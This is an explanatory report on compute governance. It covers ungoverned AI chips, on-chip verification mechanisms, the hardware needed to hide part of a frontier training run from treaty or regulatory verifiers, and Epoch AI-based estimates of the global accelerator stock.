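# How much ungoverned computing hardware exists that could be used to disguise AI training

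## What makes a processor ungoverned?

Several proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would limit the computation developers may use to train the largest AI models, require them to report large training runs, or establish a treaty under which rival states check each other's data centers. Many of these proposals depend on features inside AI chips that would report what the chips do or stop them from working without permission. An ungoverned processor is one that can do the arithmetic of AI training but has no such feature that an inspector could rely on. Data centers and gaming computers both contain such processors. A developer could in principle use them to hide part of a training run, a practice known as offloading.

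### A training run and its three parts

The model behind a chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is the search for good values for those weights. A training run starts with random values and repeats one cycle, called a training step, many thousands of times.

Each step has three parts. In the forward pass, the computer feeds the model a batch of examples, typically passages of text, and has it predict each next word. Comparing the predictions with the real text gives a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the model was. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the model from the loss and calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. These quantities are the gradients. In the optimizer step, the computer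 moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest version of this update is

new weight = old weight − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number. The methods in common use also keep running averages of past gradients for each weight, to smooth the updates.

The forward and backward passes take far more arithmetic than the optimizer step. Almost all the arithmetic of training consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. For each layer of the model, the forward pass multiplies the layer's weights by its inputs once. The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size, one to get the gradients of the weights and one to get the gradients that the layer below needs, so it takes about twice as much arithmetic. If a model has N weights and uses all of them on every token (a word or piece of a word), the forward pass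 on a batch of T tokens takes about 2NT operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight per token, and the backward pass takes about 4NT. The optimizer step takes perhaps a dozen operations per weight, however large the batch is. With a batch of a million tokens, the two passes together take about six million operations per weight.

No single chip can do this in a reasonable time, so developers split the work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes frontier developers as typically using more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100s, the data-center chip that dominated AI in 2023 and 2024. Each chip computes gradients for its share of the batch, and the chips must pool their results before the optimizer step. Large models are also too big for one chip's memory, so chips pass intermediate results to each other during both passes.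 Training at this scale therefore needs very fast links between chips.

### Why rules on AI look to chips

Computing hardware is harder to hide than training data or algorithms, which anyone can copy and send abroad in seconds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make hardware a good target for regulation. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because governments can restrict who buys advanced chips; and quantifiable, because regulators can count operations. Regulation is also easier because a few firms dominate the supply chain. O'Gara and colleagues point out that TSMC makes most of the leading chips, NVIDIA designs most of them, and ASML and a few other firms supply the manufacturing equipment.

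Rules of this kind usually measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above 10^26. The order also covered clusters of linked chips, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second (FLOP/s). A cluster at that threshold would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to do 10^25 FLOP, and less than twelve days to do 10^26. Those times assume that every chip runs at peak speed. Real training runs achieve only a fraction of that speed, called utilization, so they would take longer.

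It is easier to write a law based on the number of operations than to count those operations in a data center. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. No instrument would show that a developer had understated a run or left it out of its reports.

### What a mechanism would report or limit

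A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or attached to a chip that reports or limits how someone uses the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe mechanisms that might report how much computation a workload used, which chips took part in it, and where a chip is. They also describe two ways to limit use. Under offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a valid cryptographic license. Encrypted links between chips could cap the number that an operator can join into one cluster.

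Counting operations on the chip is the most direct of these ideas. In one design that Ansari reviews, small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would hold a usage allowance that falls with every authorized computation. Ten thousand of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Nobody has yet shown a working prototype, however, and Ansari classes on-chip metering as still requiring research and development. O'Gara and colleagues also list unsolved problems, the first of which is protecting the hardware against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states.

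Attestation is further along. It is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) or what it has run. NVIDIA described a commercial version in May 2026 as part of Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for owners of its data-center GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. A program on the server collects measurements of the GPU's current configuration, which the chip signs with a certificate stored on the device. An NVIDIA service then compares them with the values expected from untampered firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, and only on the company's two newest chip generations. A pass means that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but it doesn't show whether the chip has been used to train a model.

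Counting ungoverned chips matters because a verifier (whoever checks compliance) could miss work done elsewhere by watching only governed chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says verification must both check that declared computing was used as claimed and establish that there is no undeclared use. The second task includes confirming that no party has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of AI chips.

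### Three ways to be ungoverned

The simplest case is a chip with no built-in mechanism that would reveal its location or shut out an unlicensed user. In December 2025 NVIDIA, the leading supplier, stated that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

Other chips have a mechanism that their owners have not switched on. NVIDIA describes its monitoring service as opt-in and customer-installed, and the software can read data but cannot change what the GPU does. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service covers a little over 100,000 data-center GPUs, a small part of what the company has sold. Martin also reports that NVIDIA will now require the service for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. NVIDIA sets this condition for only one class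 of customer, so an American operator with the same chips can leave the software off.

The hardest case is a chip whose mechanism works and is running, but which the other party does not trust. Baker and colleagues note that some security features are already common in AI chips because they protect customers against hackers. Secure boot checks that the firmware is genuine when the chip starts, and Confidential Computing shields data from other users of the machine while the chip processes it. Under a treaty, however, the chip's owner may be the one with something to hide, and may be backed by a government that can pressure the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues therefore count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification, and warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. The counters that H100s already carry for operations, memory traffic and power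 have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Firmware can reach them, and they were designed for debugging, so Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering against a determined adversary.

The same processor can be governed for one verifier and ungoverned for another, so any count of ungoverned hardware depends on who the verifier is. In NVIDIA's attestation service, the company issues the certificates, supplies the reference values and runs the check. An American regulator might accept that, but a Chinese inspector would have good reason not to, just as an American inspector would have good reason to doubt a report signed by a Huawei chip. A domestic regulator that trusts the manufacturer could bring many recent chips under its rules just by ordering owners to turn on the attestation features, whereas under a treaty between rivals almost every AI chip now in service might count as ungoverned.

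People disagree about how much assurance is enough. Ansari argues against demanding hardware that no state could ever break into, and prefers the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses seals and cameras on nuclear material to reveal tampering. This lower standard would shrink the distrusted category. So would monitoring devices outside the chip that both sides have vetted, such as power meters or taps on the network cables. Baker and colleagues think some of these devices could be retrofitted to existing chips, though much of the engineering remains to be done.

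### Ungoverned is not the same as unregistered

A register records which chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Inspectors can visit a registered chip every month even if it has no built-in governance mechanism. NVIDIA already checks customers' sites after shipment to confirm that its products are still where they are allowed to be. Cloud billing records, which also need no mechanism on the chip, show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and Ansari rates them as usable for monitoring today.

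A new GPU with every security feature its maker offers may still not be on any list, because someone smuggled it or because the country it is in doesn't keep one.

The two conditions leave a verifier with different gaps. An inspector with a complete register and no mechanisms can locate and count the chips, but must rely on the owner's word, or on inferences from electricity use and paperwork, to learn what they computed. If the mechanisms are good but the register is poor, the inspector has excellent information about some of the chips and may not know that others exist.

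Lawmakers have not always distinguished between the two. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version from March 2026 that counts periodic on-site audits or inventories as such a mechanism. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can move things before it. But even surprise inspections would leave the chips ungoverned in the sense used here.

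### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no government is known to require hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips in general. The Chip Security Act would come closest to doing so. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which had yet to pass. If the bill passes with the act attached, the Commerce Department could satisfy the act with either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and the act would apply only to chips that leave the United States.

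The American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 relies on licenses, checks on customers, and monthly reports from American-owned recipients in five countries where the government sees a high risk of diversion (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Rules like these may produce a fairly good register of some exported chips.

### Four kinds of hardware and one unit

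Four kinds of hardware make up the ungoverned supply. Data-center accelerators already sold are the chips developers use for training today, and they were made before any rule could require a mechanism. Consumer graphics cards, which people buy for games, can do the same kind of arithmetic, and O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who linked large numbers of them for AI training in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service. Server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary data-center software, can train models too, but far more slowly per chip. Chips from producers outside the rules, such as Huawei's Ascend line in China, would carry whatever mechanisms their own government required.

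Most estimates add these up in a common unit, the H100-equivalent, or H100e. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database kept by the research organization Epoch AI, calculates it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the same figure for an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU, an accelerator the company designs for itself, does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it understands that the major laboratories now use them in training.

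Measuring in H100 equivalents (H100e) also makes legal thresholds easier to picture. The November export rule requires a license when a data center will supply a company from a restricted country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is roughly 760 H100e.

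Epoch AI calls H100e an "imperfect proxy" because it is based on paper specifications. One thing it leaves out is memory. During training, each weight needs room for its value, its gradient and usually two running averages. At four bytes each, these take up 16 trillion bytes for a model with a trillion weights. An H100 holds 80 billion bytes, so the model would fill 200 of them before they stored any intermediate results. A chip with the same peak speed and a third of the memory has the same H100e rating, but it would take three times as many to hold the model. Memory can also be too slow to keep the arithmetic units busy.

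H100e also leaves out link speed. A thousand chips with fast connections in one building have the same H100e as a thousand scattered across a city, but the scattered chips would spend much of each training step waiting for one another's results. H100e leaves out software too, and code tuned for one company's chips may run poorly on another's or need months of rewriting. All three omissions tend to make H100e overstate the usefulness of graphics cards and CPUs relative to the chips that developers actually train on, so a total that includes this hardware is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate of usable capacity.

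## How much hardware would an offloaded frontier run need?

A hidden cluster matters to a verifier only if it can do a useful share of a training run in a reasonable time. The number of chips needed depends on how much computation the run requires, what share of it the developer offloads to the hidden cluster, how fast the cluster's chips are, and how long the developer is willing to wait.

### From operations to chips

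Outside researchers already do a version of this calculation when they estimate how much computation went into a published model. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to do it. One is to count the operations directly from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The other is to multiply the training time by the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies the hardware method to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for roughly 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA V100s. A V100 can do 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization, so the run took

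2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

A verifier has the opposite problem, because the number of operations is given and the number of chips is unknown. Rearranging the equation, and multiplying by the share of the run that goes elsewhere, gives

chips needed = (f × C) / (P × u × t).

C is the run's total computation in FLOP, and f is the fraction of it that the developer offloads to ungoverned processors. P is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, in the number format the run uses. The utilization, u, is the fraction of that peak that the ungoverned chips achieve, and t is the time available in seconds.

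Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a developer did the same amount of training in 90 days on H100s, using 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization. An H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, half its 8-bit peak. At 35% utilization, each chip would do about 3.46 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 2.69 × 10^21 FLOP over 90 days. The whole run would therefore need roughly 186,000 H100s. If the developer offloaded two thirds of the arithmetic to ungoverned hardware, that part would need about 124,000.

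The leading developers each have several times as many chips as the 186,000 H100s in the example run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers, was using about 615,000. The example run would occupy about a tenth of OpenAI's fleet or 30% of SpaceXAI's. By the same date, NVIDIA had sold over 13 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

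These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* defines training compute the same way, and notes that the total for developing a model, including experiments, can be much higher. A developer who also had to hide the research would need more hardware than the formula gives.

### How far to trust the inputs

An estimate of 186,000 H100s may be too high. Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or about 114,000 H100s running for 90 days. For that to fit its estimate of the run's total operations, the chips must have averaged 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is above the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large distributed runs. xAI may have done some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Epoch AI warns that both rest largely on xAI's public statements, which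 are often vague. A verifier who looked only for clusters of at least 186,000 H100s could miss a run that used about 40% fewer.

The estimates for other models are rougher still. Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence, and the 90% interval for the least certain label, "speculative", runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is labelled speculative, although Epoch AI thinks the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the assumptions of the Grok 4 example, that narrower range corresponds to between 19,000 and 74,000 H100s.

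Larger runs than Grok 4's have probably taken place since. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's as the largest known run, but it also reported that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably one of them. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, gets the same figure by assuming that Anthropic could devote 300 megawatts of its late-2025 capacity to one run. That is enough power for about 200,000 H100s, which would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months of 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. This estimate is inferred from electrical power, not from anything Anthropic has disclosed about the run, so it is much weaker evidence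 than a published chip count.

Under the assumptions of the Grok 4 example, a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would need about 483,000 H100s. The commenter estimates only 200,000, mostly because 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed. Using 8-bit arithmetic would also cut the Grok 4 example from 186,000 chips to 93,000. The commenter thinks 8-bit is probably now the usual format for frontier pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. If so, the 16-bit figures in this section are about twice as high as they should be for a run that starts today.

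Number formats also complicate legal thresholds and comparisons between chips. Epoch AI counts all operations equally, whatever their number format. If a law did the same, it would become easier to break on existing hardware each time developers moved to shorter numbers. NVIDIA's new Rubin chips gained much more speed in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, so their H100e rating, which uses 8-bit speed, overstates what they could contribute to a 16-bit run.

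Utilization is ambiguous because it can be defined in two ways. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to counting computation, distinguishes the useful operations that the model's arithmetic requires from all the operations that the chips carry out. The second number is often higher because of activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. The usual estimates, including the 30–50% range, are based on useful operations, so a chip can be busy nearly all the time and still have a utilization of 40%.

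Size alone probably doesn't reduce utilization much at the scale of Grok 4. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) found in simulations that, with most of the technology of the time, utilization begins to fall at around 10^28 FLOP, twenty times the scale of Grok 4. But it simulated well-designed clusters. Hardware that is scattered over many sites, or that mixes different kinds of chip, could have far lower utilization because of slow links and mismatched speeds.

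Developers can also take longer than 90 days. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that there are economic reasons not to go beyond about nine months. Because algorithms and chips keep improving, a developer who starts later can overtake one who started a very long run earlier. But if a treaty had stopped or slowed everyone else, a cheater would lose less by waiting, and might accept a run of a year or more on fewer chips.

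The table gives the number of H100s needed for a whole run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The 10% row illustrates badly connected hardware and is not a measured value.

| Utilization | 90 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 650,000 | 325,000 | 217,000 |
| 20% | 325,000 | 163,000 | 108,000 |
| 35% | 186,000 | 93,000 | 62,000 |
| 50% | 130,000 | 65,000 | 43,000 |

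The largest chip count is fifteen times the smallest. A developer with poor hardware and plenty of time needs 217,000 chips, only slightly more than one with decent hardware and a 90-day deadline. A longer run can make up for a good deal of inefficiency, so a verifier has to consider how long a run could go unnoticed as well as how many chips could be hidden.

### What share would a developer offload?

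#### The backward pass

The backward pass is the most obvious part of training to offload, because the governed chips would then do only forward passes. A finished model also does forward passes when it answers a user's question, so an inspector would find it harder to detect the training.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so it accounts for two thirds of the total. *MFU*, a documentation page for the Kempner Institute's training software, adds a term for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others in the text. That term grows with the length of the text. It also consists of matrix multiplications, each of which needs two more in the backward pass, so the proportion stays the same.

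Two thirds of the work is the minimum for this kind of offloading, and in practice the hidden chips might have to do more. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up a great deal of memory. The governed chips could send these results, but that would mean heavy traffic between the two groups of chips. Otherwise the hidden chips would have to repeat the forward pass. They would then do all six operations per weight per token, and the example would need 186,000 H100s instead of 124,000.

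#### The optimizer step

The optimizer step involves very little arithmetic. With a batch of a million tokens, it accounts for about two in every million operations. In a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that is 10^21 FLOP, less than half of what a single H100 would contribute in 90 days. Frontier runs would use larger batches, making the optimizer's share even smaller.

Its main requirement is memory. *Estimation Discipline*, an online guide to sizing training runs, also allows 16 bytes per parameter (another word for a weight), but assigns 12 of them to the optimizer. For a model with one trillion parameters, its figures give:

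| What the chips must store | Bytes per parameter | Total for one trillion parameters | H100s needed to hold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 2 | 2 trillion bytes | 25 |
| Gradients | 2 | 2 trillion bytes | 25 |
| Optimizer's records | 12 | 12 trillion bytes | 150 |
| Total | 16 | 16 trillion bytes | 200 |

The optimizer's 12 bytes usually hold two running averages and a more precise copy of the weight, at four bytes each. A hidden machine that did only the optimizer step would need 14 trillion bytes to store these values and the incoming gradients.

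Frontier models may be much larger than this. Nesov estimates that the biggest models of 2026 have about ten trillion parameters but use only about 1.3 trillion of them on any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. The computation needed depends on the parameters in use, but the memory needed depends on all of them. At 16 bytes each, ten trillion parameters would fill the memory of 2,000 H100s, which is still only about 1% of the chips in the Grok 4 example.

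Moving the optimizer step off the governed chips would do little for a developer trying to stay under a FLOP threshold, since those chips would still do almost all the arithmetic. It could matter if the verifier identified training by looking for weight updates. The developer would then have to send the gradients out and bring the new weights back at every step. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per value, that is four terabytes per step before compression, and the network taps that Baker and colleagues discuss could in principle detect traffic on that scale.

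#### Reinforcement learning

Both calculations so far assume pretraining. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to many problems, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes only forward passes, so the backward pass is a smaller share of the total computation than in pretraining.

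In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes the usual six, four of them in the backward pass. If the model is trained on every token it generates, the backward pass is four of every eight operations, or half. If it generates three tokens for each one it is trained on, the backward pass is four of every twelve, or a third. Suppose a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP were half pretraining and half reinforcement learning at this three-to-one ratio. Backward passes would then make up half of the run's operations, and offloading them would take about 93,000 H100s instead of 124,000.

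Counting operations also understates the time that chips spend generating text. Nesov points out that memory speed limits a large model's text generation more than arithmetic speed does. If chips generated text at a third of the utilization they achieve in the rest of training, generating a token would take as much chip time as training on it. If the model trained once on each token it generated, the backward pass would be half of the operations but only a third of the chip time.

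A developer who relied heavily on reinforcement learning would therefore have less to hide. The text generation could stay on governed chips, where it would look much like answering customers, and a verifier would have to find out what the text was for. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission already tells developers to count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data toward a model's training computation. That makes the declared total more complete, but it depends on the developer declaring what the generated text was used for.

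### What the proposed thresholds imply

Many proposed rules would apply to runs much smaller than Grok 4's. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which name thresholds. A 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) would both require a license at 10^25 and prohibit runs above 10^27.

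The table converts these thresholds into H100s, under the same assumptions as before (90 days, 16-bit arithmetic and 35% utilization).

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s for the whole run | H100s for two thirds of it | Rules and proposals that use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 370 | 250 | Scher and colleagues (prohibition) |
| 10^25 | 3,700 | 2,500 | EU AI Act (extra duties); Al Ramiah and colleagues (prohibition); Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (license) |
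| 10^26 | 37,000 | 25,000 | US executive order of 2023, now revoked (reporting) |
| 10^27 | 370,000 | 250,000 | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (prohibition) |

The legal effect of crossing a compute threshold varies. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not justify the label, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A threshold of 10^26 FLOP no longer marks the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was the first model to cross it, in February 2025, and projected that around 30 notable models would have done so by the start of 2027.

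A developer who wants only to appear to comply with a FLOP limit needs to hide only the computation above the limit, not the whole run or even the whole backward pass. If the limit is L and the run needs C, the fraction to offload is 1 − L/C. A run the size of Grok 4's under a limit of 10^26 would have to hide 80% of its computation, which takes about 149,000 H100s. But a run of 1.2 × 10^25 under a limit of 10^25 would have to hide only a sixth, which takes about 740 H100s. Small violations take little hardware to conceal, so a regulator who considers 10^25 FLOP dangerous would do better to set the legal limit some way below it.

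Some proposals also limit a cluster's speed, which can be converted to a number of chips without assuming how long a training run lasts. Koopmanschap and Barten list a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s in Miotti and colleagues' proposal and 10^20 FLOP/s in Aguirre's. In 16-bit arithmetic, these caps equal the peak speed of about 10,000 and 101,000 H100s. At 35% utilization, a cluster at the lower cap would take about nine years to do 10^27 FLOP, and one at the higher cap about eleven months. Miotti and colleagues' speed limit would therefore constrain a single cluster long before their limit on total computation did. It would constrain a developer with several hidden clusters only if clusters working on the same model were counted together.

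Scher and colleagues set much lower thresholds for monitoring, at 10^22 FLOP or a cluster of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s at 35% utilization would need about three weeks to do 10^22 FLOP, but nearly six years to do 10^24. That gives the verifier a wide margin, because a cluster would come under monitoring long before it could break the prohibition by itself. However, the rules would also cover a very large number of small owners.

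All of these thresholds would have to fall over time to keep the same level of AI capability out of reach. Epoch AI uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year, with a 90% interval from two to six. At that rate, matching a model that took 186,000 H100s would take 62,000 a year later and 21,000 a year after that, even without better chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that thresholds would have to fall, and conclude that hidden facilities become the hardest part of enforcement as they do. Their analysis covers only AI accelerators, and they leave open whether consumer graphics cards and CPUs could also support a violation. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, those processors would have to replace only 370 H100s.

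## How much data-center AI hardware without governance mechanisms already exists?

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold data-center AI accelerators with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100e. A training run the size of Grok 4's (186,000 H100s for 90 days) would occupy less than 1% of that capacity. Hardly any of these chips were running a governance mechanism that a verifier could use. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service includes about 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were the company's fastest chips of 2025, they would amount to about 250,000 H100e, or just over 1% of the total.

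### The total, and what has happened since

Epoch AI's first published total, in January 2026, was more than 15 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, excluding the servers and cooling around them. The figure of 20 million comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) and covers chips through the end of December 2025.

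Not all of these chips were in operation by then. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, though it later cut this to weeks. If the whole industry lagged by one quarter, about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, and if it lagged by two, about 12 million were. A verifier should still count the uninstalled chips, because they could be installed somewhere other than where their buyers planned.

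The total is now much larger. Epoch AI's research page *AI chips* reported in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e. If they then grew by 26% a quarter, or 2.5-fold a year, sales in the first nine months of 2026 added about 19 million, for a total of roughly 40 million by the end of September. Twofold annual growth would give a total of 37 million, and threefold growth 41 million. The starting figure of 20 million is also uncertain, so the true total could lie well outside that range.

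### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Most chip designers do not publish how many chips they sell. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI starts from the revenue that the company reports each quarter from AI computing products and divides it among chip models, using what executives told investors about the mix. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price:

chips sold = (revenue × model's share) / average price.

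For example, it estimates that NVIDIA sold about 541,000 B300s, the later version of its Blackwell chip, in the third quarter of 2025. At an average price of $43,000, those sales brought in about $23 billion. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so they added almost 1.4 million H100e.

Price is the weak point of the estimate, because the number of chips is inversely proportional to it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2025 between $22,000 and $30,000, and the lower price implies 36% more chips than the higher one. NVIDIA also sells some GPUs inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip. One breakdown put the price of an eight-GPU H100 server 38% above that of the GPUs alone. Other companies assemble most of the servers, so the effect on NVIDIA's average is smaller, and Epoch AI widens its price ranges to account for it.

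A statement by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provides one direct check on the results. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, excluding sales to China. He counted each Blackwell as two GPUs because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the usual count is 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Blackwell difference matters more than the Hopper difference because each Blackwell is faster. If Huang's number is right, the model misses Blackwells equivalent to about 1.2 million H100e, which is more computing power than AMD had sold in total.

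Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which handles their physical design and manufacture. Broadcom reported almost exactly $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025 and said that about 65% of it came from custom accelerators. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. It estimates what each TPU costs Broadcom to make from the prices of silicon, memory and packaging, then adds a profit margin of around 60% of the selling price. A seventh-generation TPU that costs about $5,000 to make would sell for about $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue.

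The estimates for Amazon's chips were the least certain until Amazon disclosed a figure in February 2026. Epoch AI had inferred from the size of Amazon's data centers that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon said it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the cut, which removed about 750,000 H100e, enough for four training runs the size of Grok 4's. Two months earlier, new assumptions about which TPUs Google was buying had raised the estimate of total TPU capacity by 36%. Revisions this large indicate the possible error better than the published intervals, which account for uncertain inputs but not for a wrong method.

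Epoch AI bases its estimate for AMD on the company's statement that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and on reported prices of $10,000 to $15,000 for that year's main model.

### What the estimates leave out

The sales data begin in 2022 for NVIDIA, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for the rest. An older Epoch AI series goes back further but covers only NVIDIA. If its figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, which fits its numbers for the H100, the data-center chips NVIDIA sold before 2022 add up to about 330,000 H100e. That is under 2% of the 2025 total, but enough for one training run the size of Grok 4's with many chips left over.

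Epoch AI's count also leaves out smaller chip designers. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, most of them probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has published little about how many of its Maia chips it uses. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory that year and probably fell well short. Start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq sell specialized chips in unknown numbers. Epoch AI thinks all the designers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but says its research on some of them was shallow. Ten percent of the 2025 total would be 2 million H100e, so these designers' chips could provide up to ten times the hardware for the example run.

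New entrants are arriving too. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has begun shipping a first generation of chips for OpenAI.

The estimates are totals of all chips sold, including those since retired.

### The stock by designer and generation

The table adds up the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's sales data, but uses Amazon's number in place of Epoch's superseded Trainium2 figures. The last column divides each stock by the example run's 186,000 H100s.

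| Chips | Main years of sale | Stock (million H100e) | Low to high | Runs the size of Grok 4's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA Volta (V100) | 2017–2020 | 0.1 | not estimated | 0.6 |
| NVIDIA Ampere (A100, A800) | 2020–2023 | 0.5 | 0.5–0.9 | 3 |
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | 2022–2025 | 4.6 | 3.9–5.5 | 25 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200, B300) | from late 2024 | 6.4 | 5.5–7.5 | 34 |
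| Google TPU | from late 2022 | 3.1 | 2.2–4.1 | 17 |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | from 2024 | 1.0 | 0.9–1.2 | 5 |
| AMD Instinct | from 2024 | 1.0 | 0.7–1.4 | 5 |

For Hopper, Blackwell, the TPUs and AMD, the low and high figures are sums of the 5th and 95th percentiles of each quarter's estimate. This method assumes that the errors all run in the same direction, so the true ranges are probably narrower. The NVIDIA figures stop in late October 2025, the TPU figures in early November and the AMD figures at the end of September. Sales in the rest of the year and about 0.7 million H100e of Chinese chips account for most of the gap between the table and 20 million. NVIDIA's total had passed 13 million by the end of December, which implies about 8 million for Blackwell.

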